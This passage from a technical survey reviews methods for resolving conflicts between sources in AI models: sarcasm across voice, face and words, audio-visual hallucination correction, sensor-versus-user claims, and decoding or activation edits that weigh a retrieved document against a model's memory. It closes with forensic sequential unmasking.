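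To check whether DCR handles severe conflicts properly once deployed, a designer would have to pay people to label the words, voice and picture separately in a sample of clips from the application. New clips don't come with these labels. The agent doesn't need them, but without them nobody can tell which of its choices concerned a severe conflict.

### When the contradiction carries the meaning

Yu and colleagues illustrate the agent's work with a clip in which someone sarcastically says "Zhang Yang, Thank you." The words are positive if read literally. DCR relies on the face and voice instead and correctly scores the clip as negative, at −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1.

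That is enough to tell that the speaker is displeased, but not that the thank-you was sarcastic.

*Mitigating Multimodal Inconsistency via Cognitive Dual-Pathway Reasoning for Intent Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says something negative with a cheerful face and voice. The right label is "joke", but a system needs the words as well as the face and voice to recognize it. If it keeps only the words, it will label the remark as criticism, and if it keeps only the face and voice, it will miss that the words were harsh.

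Their system keeps all three channels and changes their weights. One part of it builds a representation $Z_{\text{int}}$ from what the channels have in common, and another builds $Z_{\text{rea}}$ from what is specific to each, giving less weight to channels that seem unreliable. The final representation is

$$Z = (1-\lambda)\,Z_{\text{int}} + \lambda\,Z_{\text{rea}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of conflict. When channels disagree, the system therefore pays more attention to their differences. This may still reduce the influence of an unreliable channel, but it lets the classifier learn that harsh words with a smile often mean a joke.

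### Weakening a channel inside the model

Large models that process audio and video together do not produce separate predictions that an agent could choose between. Liu and colleagues' method, Omni-Woodpecker, therefore runs the model on separate inputs and compares the results to determine which channel to protect and which to suppress. It then edits the model's internal activations without retraining.

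Suppose a video shows a dog, the sound track has no barking, and a user asks, "Is the dog barking?" A model may say yes because dogs in videos often bark. Omni-Woodpecker first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both. Let $\pi_A$, $\pi_V$ and $\pi_{AV}$ be the probabilities that the model gives to these three replies. The scores for audio and video are

$$\rho_A = \pi_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{AV}, \qquad \rho_V = \pi_V + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{AV}.$$

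If one channel's score is more than 0.12 higher than the other's, the method protects that channel. Otherwise it uses fallback rules, starting with the wording of the question. On two benchmarks, it chose the intended channel for 99.48% of the questions.

Here the method protects the audio, so it runs the model once on the full input and once on the question with audio alone. If both runs give the same answer, it returns that answer. If the full input gives "yes" and the audio alone gives "no", it runs the model on the video alone and on the question alone. It selects the video for suppression if the video alone also gives "yes" and the model attends clearly more to the video than to the audio. If the method can't tell whether the video or the wording of the question caused the "yes", it doesn't intervene.

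The correction uses the differences between these runs. Let $z$ be the model's activations at the end of the question with the full input. The direction $u$ represents the audio evidence, and comes mainly from comparing the audio run with the question-only run. The direction $p$ represents the competing influence. To find it, the method takes the difference between the full run and the audio run, then removes any part of that difference that lies along $u$. Finally, $g$ measures how much audio evidence is missing from the full run. Leaving out a factor that scales the whole correction, the new activations are

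$$\tilde{z} = z - 0.95\,(z \cdot p)\,p + 0.10\,g\,u.$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, the first measuring audio evidence and the second measuring the competing influence. If the full run gives $(1, 4)$ and the audio run gives $(3, 0)$, then $g = 2$. The correction cuts the second number from 4 to 0.2 and raises the first from 1 to 1.2. Because $p$ is at right angles to $u$, reducing the competing influence can't also remove audio evidence. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the method also adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between tokens.

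Liu and colleagues tested this on CMM and AVHBench, two sets of questions about sounds and sights that may or may not be present. The correction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B from 73.2% to 86.1% on CMM and from 75.1% to 83.7% on AVHBench. VideoLLaMA2-AV gained 4.6 and 3.9 points, respectively. On CMM, Qwen's accuracy on absent things rose from 57.0% to 85.5%, but its accuracy on present things fell from 89.5% to 86.7%.

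### Weakening compared with removing

The researchers also tried removing a channel completely. For this comparison, they scored the model's preference between "yes" and "no" directly. This made the uncorrected Qwen model more accurate, which left less room for improvement.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | VideoLLaMA2-AV |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both channels | 82.06% | 76.85% |
| Audio alone for every question | 69.71% | 69.91% |
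| Video alone for every question | 71.42% | 66.15% |
| Only the channel the question is about | 84.28% | 77.56% |
| Both channels, with Omni-Woodpecker | 84.91% | 78.99% |

Always dropping the same channel lowered scores by 7 to 12 points. Dropping the irrelevant channel for each question raised them by only 0.7 points for VideoLLaMA2-AV and 2.2 for Qwen. Omni-Woodpecker did slightly better than this per-question removal on both models, even though it had to infer which channel was irrelevant and the removal test used the benchmark's labels.

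An engineer could therefore get most of the benefit for Qwen by withholding the irrelevant channel. This is useful when developers don't give access to a model's activations, which Omni-Woodpecker needs. Withholding a channel may not help every model. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the unrelated modality in tests of false claims about film clips, some models detected more of the claims and one detected fewer.

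Dropping a channel fails when the question is about how the channels relate. One part of AVHBench asks whether a sound track and a video belong together, which a model can't determine from either alone. For these questions, Omni-Woodpecker preserves both audio and video as evidence and instead suppresses the expectations the model forms from the question's wording. This raised Qwen's accuracy on them from 74.5% to 81.1%. Three other methods for reducing such errors lowered it to between 51.4% and 68.0%. All three had improved Qwen's answers to AVHBench's single-channel questions, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the drop.

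Omni-Woodpecker also depends on questions that point to a channel. "Is the dog barking?" is about sound, so the picture is at most indirect evidence, and a visible dog doesn't contradict a silent sound track. But a smartwatch's motion data and the wearer's message both bear directly on the question "What is the wearer doing?" If the two conflict, a system needs to know which is more likely to be right, and Omni-Woodpecker doesn't estimate this. It also can't restore evidence that the model misperceives even when given only the right channel.

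### When the model can't read the remaining channel

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the smartwatch example, tested how language models handle such conflicts. They built 252 cases in which a user's claim contradicts sensor data: 144 about physical activity, 48 about events in a smart home and 60 about health. The sensors were always right. Each case had four possible answers, one supported by the sensors and another by the user's claim.

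The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-35B. Together they produced 576 results on the activity cases. The table shows how often each model followed the sensors and how often it followed the user on the larger of the two activity sets. The remaining answers followed neither.

| Model | Activity: sensors / user | Smart home: sensors / user | Health: sensors / user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
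| Qwen3-4B | 0% / 100% | 10.4% / 89.6% | 55.0% / 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% / 90.0% | 10.4% / 83.3% | 5.0% / 11.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% / 100% | 8.3% / 91.7% | 25.0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0% / 98.8% | 37.5% / 62.5% | 51.7% / 10.0% |

The models almost never followed the sensors on physical activity. The format of the data seems to matter more here than the training that makes chat models agree with users, because the Llama model was a base model without that training and behaved much like the others. The activity data consisted of raw measurements such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", while the health data had readable labels such as "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm". The smart-home logs were in between, with room names attached to sensor codes. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

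Measurements inside the models support this explanation. Adding a source to the prompt changes the model's activations by some amount $\delta$, but only part of that change can affect the choice among the four answers. Zhang and colleagues calculate

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\|\delta_r\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $\delta_r$ is the part that can affect the choice. (They first remove a component of $\delta$ that has no effect on the answer.) On the activity cases, this ratio was 0.03 to 0.08 for the sensor data and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claim. In a model of Llama's size, a random change would give about 0.03, and Llama's actual figure for the sensor data was 0.027. The numbers took up space in the prompt but barely moved Llama toward any answer.

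This makes it misleading to say that the models trusted the user over the sensors. A person given acceleration readings in an unfamiliar notation would also rely on what the wearer said.

The researchers tried to correct the imbalance with Geometric Authority Calibration, which runs the model once with both sources and once with only the question, then blends the two runs' activations in certain layers. In the published comparison, the run with both sources had a weight of just 0.1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, meaning those that followed the sensors.

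| Model and task | No correction | With correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, activity (80 cases) | 0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, activity (64 cases) | 0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activity (80 cases) | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activity (64 cases) | 1.6% | 21.9% |

Random guessing among four answers would give 25% accuracy, so these gains are less impressive than they look. Qwen's best result was 22 correct answers out of 80, about two more than guessing would get. The correction appears to have stopped the models from following the user without getting them to use the sensors. This is expected because the question-only run contains neither source, so blending it in weakens both. When the models had sensor data and no contradictory claim, the correction also reduced accuracy, from 28.6–40.5% to 23.0–29.0%.

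In another experiment, pushing the activations directly toward the sensor-supported answer reversed 80.2% of the models' errors, while pushing them in random directions reversed none. This confirms that the experiment targeted the part of the activations that determines the answer, but the method can't be used to resolve conflicts because choosing the direction requires knowing the right answer.

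Suppressing the user's message is therefore pointless if the model can't interpret the remaining sensor data. Rewriting that data in words raised Llama's accuracy over all tasks from 4.0% to 15.5%, but left Qwen3-4B's at 15.1%. It would make more sense for a classifier built for motion data to interpret the readings first. The software could then compare "walking, 90%" with the user's message, and would still have a usable answer if it dropped either one.

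### Removing an input and telling a model to ignore it

Software can withhold an image from a model, or it can include the image and tell the model to ignore it. The second option is easier to add to an existing product because it takes only a sentence in the prompt, but it is much less reliable.

In the experiments with false captions, Hua and colleagues told each model which source to report. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the picture when the prompt asked what the caption said. Both models could do the task with the caption alone, so the image was interfering. Probes trained on the models' activations could identify both the pictured object and the captioned one with high accuracy, so the models had encoded both sources but often reported the wrong one.

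Some of Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads affect this selection. Hua and colleagues found "router heads" that promote whichever source the prompt asks for. Multiplying the output of one such head by 10 raised Qwen's accuracy at reporting CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5%, and at reporting Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 92.3%. But on captions about bird colors, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.2%. Other heads always promote the same modality. Amplifying one of these made Qwen better at reporting Pascal VOC images, but cut its accuracy on the captions from 86.0% to 55.0%.

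The MC² experiments compare instructions and removal more directly. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tried to turn each of four models toward the source it tended to neglect. They used an instruction and, separately, a steering method that adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average difference in activations between prompts asking for a text-based answer and prompts asking for an image-based one. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the requested source.

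| Model | Requested source | No instruction | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | Text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% |

On these items, removing the conflicting source worked far better than asking the model to disregard it. All four models answered over 95% of the questions correctly when they had only the requested source. When they had both sources, telling Qwen2.5-VL to rely on the text made almost no difference. The instruction had more effect on the other three models, but only LLaVA-OneVision followed it more than half the time. Some of the remaining answers were uncertain or changed with the order of the options, so not all of them followed the wrong source.

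All four are small open models from 2024 and 2025, and larger or newer ones may follow such instructions better. A designer can easily test whether a model does by asking the same questions with the unwanted image, with a contradictory image, and with no image. If the answers depend on which image is present, the model isn't following the instruction.

An advantage of instructing the model to ignore the image is that it can still use the image if the user's next question needs it. Software that withholds the image has to decide at every turn whether to send it. It also has to check the rest of the prompt, because a caption or an earlier answer that describes the image can bring the conflict back as text.

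## Suppressing memory or documents in language models

An engineer who wants a model to follow a document that contradicts its parametric memory has to weaken the memory's influence, because the memory is not a separate input that can be removed. If the document is the unreliable source, the engineer can weaken its influence in the same way or leave it out.

### Subtracting the model's memory

This line of work began with context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. In one of their examples, LLaMA answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, even though a document in its prompt listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

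A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one, a step called decoding. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. The run without the document shows what memory alone supports. For a token $y$, the ratio $p_{\text{with}}(y)/p_{\text{without}}(y)$ measures how much the document raised its probability. The method multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power $a$ that the engineer chooses:

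$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right)^{a} = \frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)^{1+a}}{p_{\text{without}}(y)^{a}}$$

It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With $a=0$ this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used $a=0.5$ for summaries and $a=1$ for questions where the model's memory conflicts with the document.

Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.1 without it, and gives "two" a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.9 without it. With $a=1$, "three" scores $0.6^2/0.1 = 3.6$ and "two" scores $0.4^2/0.9 \approx 0.18$. After rescaling, "three" has a probability of about 95%.

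The method can also reverse an answer. With this memory and $a=1$, it selects "three" whenever the document raises the probability of "three" above 25%, whereas ordinary decoding would still select "two" if that probability were below 50%.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents had the true answer replaced with a different name. LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer to 9.6% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

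The names that NQ-Swap substitutes into its documents are generally false, so a model that answered truthfully would score close to zero. The test measures whether a model follows the document, which is the right goal only if someone has already established that the document is reliable.

### When the document is wrong

The formula doesn't account for which answer is true. If a document names Lyon as the capital of France, and "Lyon" and "Paris" have the same probabilities as "three" and "two" above, context-aware decoding raises "Lyon" from 60% to 95%. Software could have treated the original split between the two cities as a sign of conflict and a reason to abstain or run another check, but after the adjustment the model appears to have almost no doubt.

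Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, describe a family of methods that includes this one:

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\tau}\,p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\tau}$$

Memory alone corresponds to $\tau=0$, ordinary decoding to $\tau=1$, and context-aware decoding with $a=1$ to $\tau=2$. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two runs, while values above 1 push the answer away from memory. In the example, the probability of the document's answer rises steadily:

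| $\tau$ | Probability of the document's answer |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 85% |
| 2 | 95% |

The document's answer overtakes the remembered one at about $\tau=0.84$. If an engineer fixes $\tau$ above this value, the model answers "three" for Argentina but "Lyon" for France. Below it, the model answers "Paris" for France but "two" for Argentina.

Several earlier methods build on context-aware decoding by varying the strength of the adjustment. AdaCAD (2025) sets $a$ to a measure of how much the two runs differ, COIECD (2024) switches between two settings token by token, and CoCoA (2025) combines three signals of conflict. Jiang and colleagues classify all of them as methods that mostly amplify the document's influence beyond its normal level, so they offer little protection when the document is false.

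### Choosing a side for each token

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move in either direction. It compares the highest probability in each run and treats the more confident run as more trustworthy. It also calculates $s$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common:

$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1+s & \text{if } \max p_{\text{with}} > \max p_{\text{without}} \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

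In the example, the highest probability is 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, so ARR moves toward memory. The divergence is 0.21, which gives $\tau=0.79$ and lowers the document's answer from 60% to 46%, making the remembered answer slightly more likely. This is correct for Paris but wrong for Argentina, where the model was confident of an outdated fact.

To test both situations, the researchers first asked each model every question in three wordings without a document. They kept the questions that the model got right all three times or wrong all three times, and then added a true or a false document. For two of the four models, the table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

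| Model and method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
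| Qwen2.5 7B, AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

With ordinary decoding, both models already dropped nearly all the correct answers they had memorized when a false document contradicted them, as did Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. There was therefore little need for a method that makes these models rely more on documents.

Context-aware decoding did badly even when the document was right, partly because it also distorts the probability of the token that ends an answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly wrote "Sudan" but then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. An exact-match score counts all of these as errors, so it overstates how misinformed the models were.

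ARR is the only method in the comparison that recovered a substantial share of the correct memories, but it still lost most of them. It also did worse than ordinary decoding in most tests where the document was reliable, which Jiang and colleagues play down. When the document was right and memory was wrong, ARR scored 2 to 4 points lower on every model except Llama 3 8B. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with reliable documents, it cut Qwen2.5 7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4%.

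Whether ARR is worth using depends on how often the documents are wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, the table implies that ARR beats ordinary decoding if the document is wrong in more than about 20% of conflicts. Leaving the document out gave a correct answer in 74% of the cases where memory was right, and in almost none of the others. Omitting the document therefore beats ARR only if the document is wrong in more than about 60% of conflicts. These estimates exclude questions with no conflict, which are probably the majority. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that conflicts are rare in documents that real systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate their effects.

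A method should therefore do little damage when the sources agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (DCRD) with this in mind. A small classifier reads the model's attention weights and predicts whether document and memory conflict. If it predicts no conflict, the model decodes as usual. Otherwise, DCRD uses context-aware decoding with an adjustable strength:

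$$a_{\text{adj}} = \frac{a}{1+\lambda \hat{s}}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a score meant to measure how closely the model is following the document, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score matters. DCRD intervenes more strongly when the model follows the document less. But the published formula for $\hat{s}$ is the share of attention going to the model's own output, which seems to measure the opposite.

DCRD nevertheless did well in tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. With Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.2% to 65.3%. On TriviaQA, where the documents were reliable, it scored 88.0%, close to ordinary decoding's 88.6%, while context-aware decoding fell to 55.8%. But DCRD has no setting that favors memory. If it detects that a false document contradicts a correct memory, it pushes the model further toward the false answer.

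*Accept or Repair* (2026) delays that push until the model has given a first answer. It keeps the answer if the retrieved passage supports it, and otherwise repairs it with contrastive decoding, the general name for methods that compare two runs in this way. When the passage is false, a correct answer from memory counts as unsupported and becomes a candidate for repair.

All the decoding methods described here need token probabilities, so an engineer can't apply them to a commercial model that returns only text.

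### Intervening inside the model

Decoding methods adjust token probabilities after the model computes them. Other methods intervene earlier, in the hidden state, which is the running set of activations that each layer adds to. Researchers can convert the hidden state into token probabilities at any layer to see which answer is most probable at that point.

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) did this in *CoRect* for 500 questions on which the document and the model's memory conflicted. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. In 128 of those, it dropped from first place only at the last step. Ma and colleagues attribute this to feed-forward modules, parts of each layer that store facts and can overwrite what the model has taken from the document. They acknowledge that some of these changes may be legitimate steps in reasoning.

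Their method first picks a target token. It favors tokens that the full prompt makes much more likely than the instructions alone do, and that the model attends to in the text. It then looks for layers whose feed-forward module lowers the target's score. If $u_l$ is the module's contribution at layer $l$ and $w$ is the direction that represents the target, the method adds

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

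wherever $u_l \cdot w$ is negative. For example, if $w=(1,0)$ and a module contributes $(-2,3)$, then $\alpha=1$ adds $(2,0)$ and leaves $(0,3)$. The module no longer opposes the target, and the rest of its contribution is unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ turns the opposition into support.

CoRect raised NQ-Swap scores by 10 to 27 points on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, and context-aware decoding did about as well on three of the four. CoRect had a clearer advantage on the original Natural Questions, where it improved every model by 2 to 10 points, while context-aware decoding made three of them worse. In this study, context-aware decoding lowered the Natural Questions score of an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B by less than 1 point, but in Jiang and colleagues' tests it cut the base version's score by more than half. The damage evidently varies a great deal with the model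 version and the test setup.

CoRect has the same weakness as DCRD when the document is wrong. It selects its target token largely by how much the prompt favors it, so a false name in the document can become the target. The method would then remove the model's resistance to that name.

Another way to suppress a source is to switch off attention heads. Researchers had proposed that some heads promote remembered facts while others promote facts from the prompt, and that switching off one group would make the model follow the other source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by asking Gemma 2B for the capitals of countries after giving it a false capital, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting details.

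With the single sentence, switching off either of two influential heads made the false capital more likely, by 0.13 and 0.11, so these heads had been pushing the output toward the memorized answer. With the paragraph, switching off the same heads made the false capital less likely, by 0.17 and 0.13, so they were now pushing the output toward the document's answer. An intervention tuned on short statements could therefore have the opposite effect on full articles.

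Combining useful interventions can also reduce their benefit. With the false paragraph, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the component whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. With the top ten switched off, it was 0.14. Changing an early layer alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than they did when the researchers tested them individually.

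Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to address both problems. It uses a few example questions to find heads that affect the answer in the same direction for every type of conflict. It then runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, and again while adding scaled copies of them. Because the copies come from an undisturbed run, the interventions don't distort one another's measurements. Across six models, including Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 7B, JuICE mostly outperformed earlier methods. It can favor either memory or the document, but the engineer still has to choose between them.

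Results on artificial conflicts may not carry over to real ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* gave four models contradictory facts in training, then replaced the output of one attention layer to change which fact they reported. Replacing the best layer's output changed OPT 2.7B's answer in 66.5% of cases when the facts were about invented people, but in only 30.3% when they were real facts that were disputed or changing. For Qwen3 4B, the rates were 58.6% and 27.4%. These conflicts were within the models' memory, so the results are only indirect evidence about conflicts involving documents.

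Models also suppress their own memories without outside intervention. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested vision-language models by giving them false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks, and referring to each subject by name or with a photograph. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture.

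The researchers traced this difference to timing. When a name appears in text, early attention to the conflicting statement weakens the modules that would recall facts about the subject. Recognizing a building in a photograph takes more layers, so the weakening comes too late. When the researchers blocked attention from the name to the false statement, the models shifted strongly toward their memories, but blocking it from the photograph had little effect. The gap also appeared in Qwen2.5-VL and Ministral 3 models, though not for every type of fact, and was nearly absent in Gemma 3 27B. An engineer who uses only text questions to test how well a model follows documents could therefore badly misjudge how well it will follow them when the question is about a photograph.

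### Discarding text before the model reads it

A retrieval system can also suppress the document by discarding all or part of it before the model writes an answer. This works with any model because it only shortens the prompt, although the filter itself may need access to a model's internals.

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe Swin-VIB, a filter for retrieved text, in *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs*. It divides the text into windows of seven tokens and runs each through a language model to collect attention patterns. Small classifiers, one per layer, estimate whether each window is clear enough to be useful. The filter averages their estimates, discards windows whose average is below a threshold, and adds the rest to the question.

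With Llama 2 7B, the filter raised accuracy on a set of questions called ConflictQA from 79.7% to 84.0%. On DRUID, which uses real evidence for and against claims, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 63.2%. The gain for Qwen3 8B was similar on ConflictQA but less than 2 points on DRUID.

ConflictQA favors relying on documents, because Llama 2 7B answered only 20.6% of its questions correctly from memory. When the model received conflicting text, it kept 16.9% of those correct answers. The filter raised this to 29.4%, which accounts for more than half of the filter's overall gain, but the model still lost about 7 in 10 of the answers it had gotten right from memory.

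The training procedure helps explain why the filter doesn't protect memory better. Wang and colleagues taught the classifiers to accept windows from a single source, whether it supported or contradicted the model's memory. They made the examples to reject by switching between a supporting text and a contradicting one every four tokens. The classifiers learned to detect jumbled evidence rather than false claims. A fluent, consistent and entirely false article should pass easily, even if an attacker planted it.

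Filtering in short windows also risks separating a claim from the words that qualify it. A seven-token window may contain a name and a date but not the words "according to a retracted report" that came just before them. Discarding whole documents would avoid this, but would also remove anything else useful in them.

### Which source the task needs

These methods need someone to decide which source the model should use, and the right choice can change from one request to the next even when the facts stay the same. *Task Matters* tested this by giving models the same conflicts in different tasks. Some tasks required the model to answer only from a passage, some only from memory, and some from both. In one example, a model's answer from memory is that boulders from an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and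 an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

On the memory-only tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory. This fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory passage and 71.8% with an implausible one, although the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge. On the passage-only tasks, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake of relying on its memory, and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Five smaller models, from the Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, also did worse under conflict on both kinds of task. Copying a sentence from the passage was the only task that conflict barely affected.

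When the researchers strengthened the document by adding an explanation of why the passage was right, models did better on tasks that had to be answered from the passage alone and worse on tasks that had to be answered from memory alone. On tasks that asked for both views, suppressing either source would have removed half of the correct answer.

Grading is a less obvious case. Developers often use one language model to check whether another's answer matches a reference answer, and the grader should then ignore its own opinion of the facts. In *Task Matters*, a passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with remedies that included motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model repeated the passage, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That objection would be sensible from a medical adviser,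 but the grader only had to judge whether the answer matched the reference.

Text can also displace a correct memory without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites 2024 research by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not use their stored knowledge in over 60% of cases when the prompt included other text, even irrelevant text. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* might fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. A filter that removes only contradictory text would leave that passage in the prompt.

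More recent tests suggest that this effect varies widely between models. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false capital and then asked for the real one, sometimes with a paragraph about plant cells in between. The paragraph raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital from 29% to 93%, but often lowered it for Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. The wording of the question mattered even more. Beginning it with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed Qwen3-14B's rate of relying on memory by 95 points. When a model ignores a document, it is therefore worth rewording the prompt before editing activations.

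Jeripity Venkata measured how much a direct instruction affects whether a model follows a false document. The questions covered well-known and obscure subjects, and each came with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document in three conditions: the document simply preceded the question, the model had already answered in an earlier turn, or the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

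| Model | Document, then question | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models did so every time. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, one sentence of instruction achieved most of what the decoding methods attempt, whether the aim was to suppress memory or the document, without access to token probabilities. It was much less effective for Llama and DeepSeek. The result may also depend on the documents. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 did badly despite a similar instruction, but it was given full passages with a plausible alternative, not a bare false sentence.

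Answering first made four of the models noticeably more resistant to the document, especially on famous subjects. Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of the obscure questions but only 72% of the well-known ones. Trusting memory more on well-known subjects is reasonable if familiar memories are reliable, but a model can know a fact very well and still be out of date. In an experiment Augenstein describes, documents were more persuasive about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Retrieval systems need nearly the opposite, since much of their purpose is to supply facts that have changed since the model's training.

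## Deferring a source until later

A system that deletes one of two conflicting sources can't recover if it deleted the wrong one. Deferral keeps both available by delaying either one source or the answer.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have worked out in detail how to delay a source. A fingerprint examiner compares trace evidence, such as a smudged print from a crime scene, with reference material, such as a suspect's prints. An examiner who studies the suspect's prints first may see their features in the smudge. *Biased and Biasing* describes this as circular reasoning and connects it with the FBI's false identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, from a print linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear procedure partly in response to that error.

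Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed such a procedure for DNA analysis. A crime-scene sample may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, so analysts have to interpret it. The analyst first lists the alleles (genetic variants) in the sample, estimates how many people contributed, judges how likely the test is to have missed something, and writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person. The analyst sees the profile of anyone who should be in the sample, such as the victim, only after completing these steps, and then calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the whole file keeps irrelevant details, such as a confession, away from the analyst.

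*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) developed this into linear sequential unmasking (LSU). Examiners still judge the trace evidence first, but they also record how confident they are. An examiner who was unsure may reasonably revise the judgement after seeing the reference material. If the examiner was confident, the laboratory can forbid a revision or subject it to extra scrutiny, such as a blind review by a colleague. Examiners also document any changes, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which false identifications often involved substantial revisions after the examiner had seen the reference material. Interpreting that finding also requires knowing how often correct identifications involved such revisions.

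An expanded version from 2021, LSU-E, gives criteria for ordering all the information an expert needs. The expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading the medical history. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a tool that helps laboratories apply these criteria to casework.

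### Does it reduce bias?

There is much more evidence for the bias than for the remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

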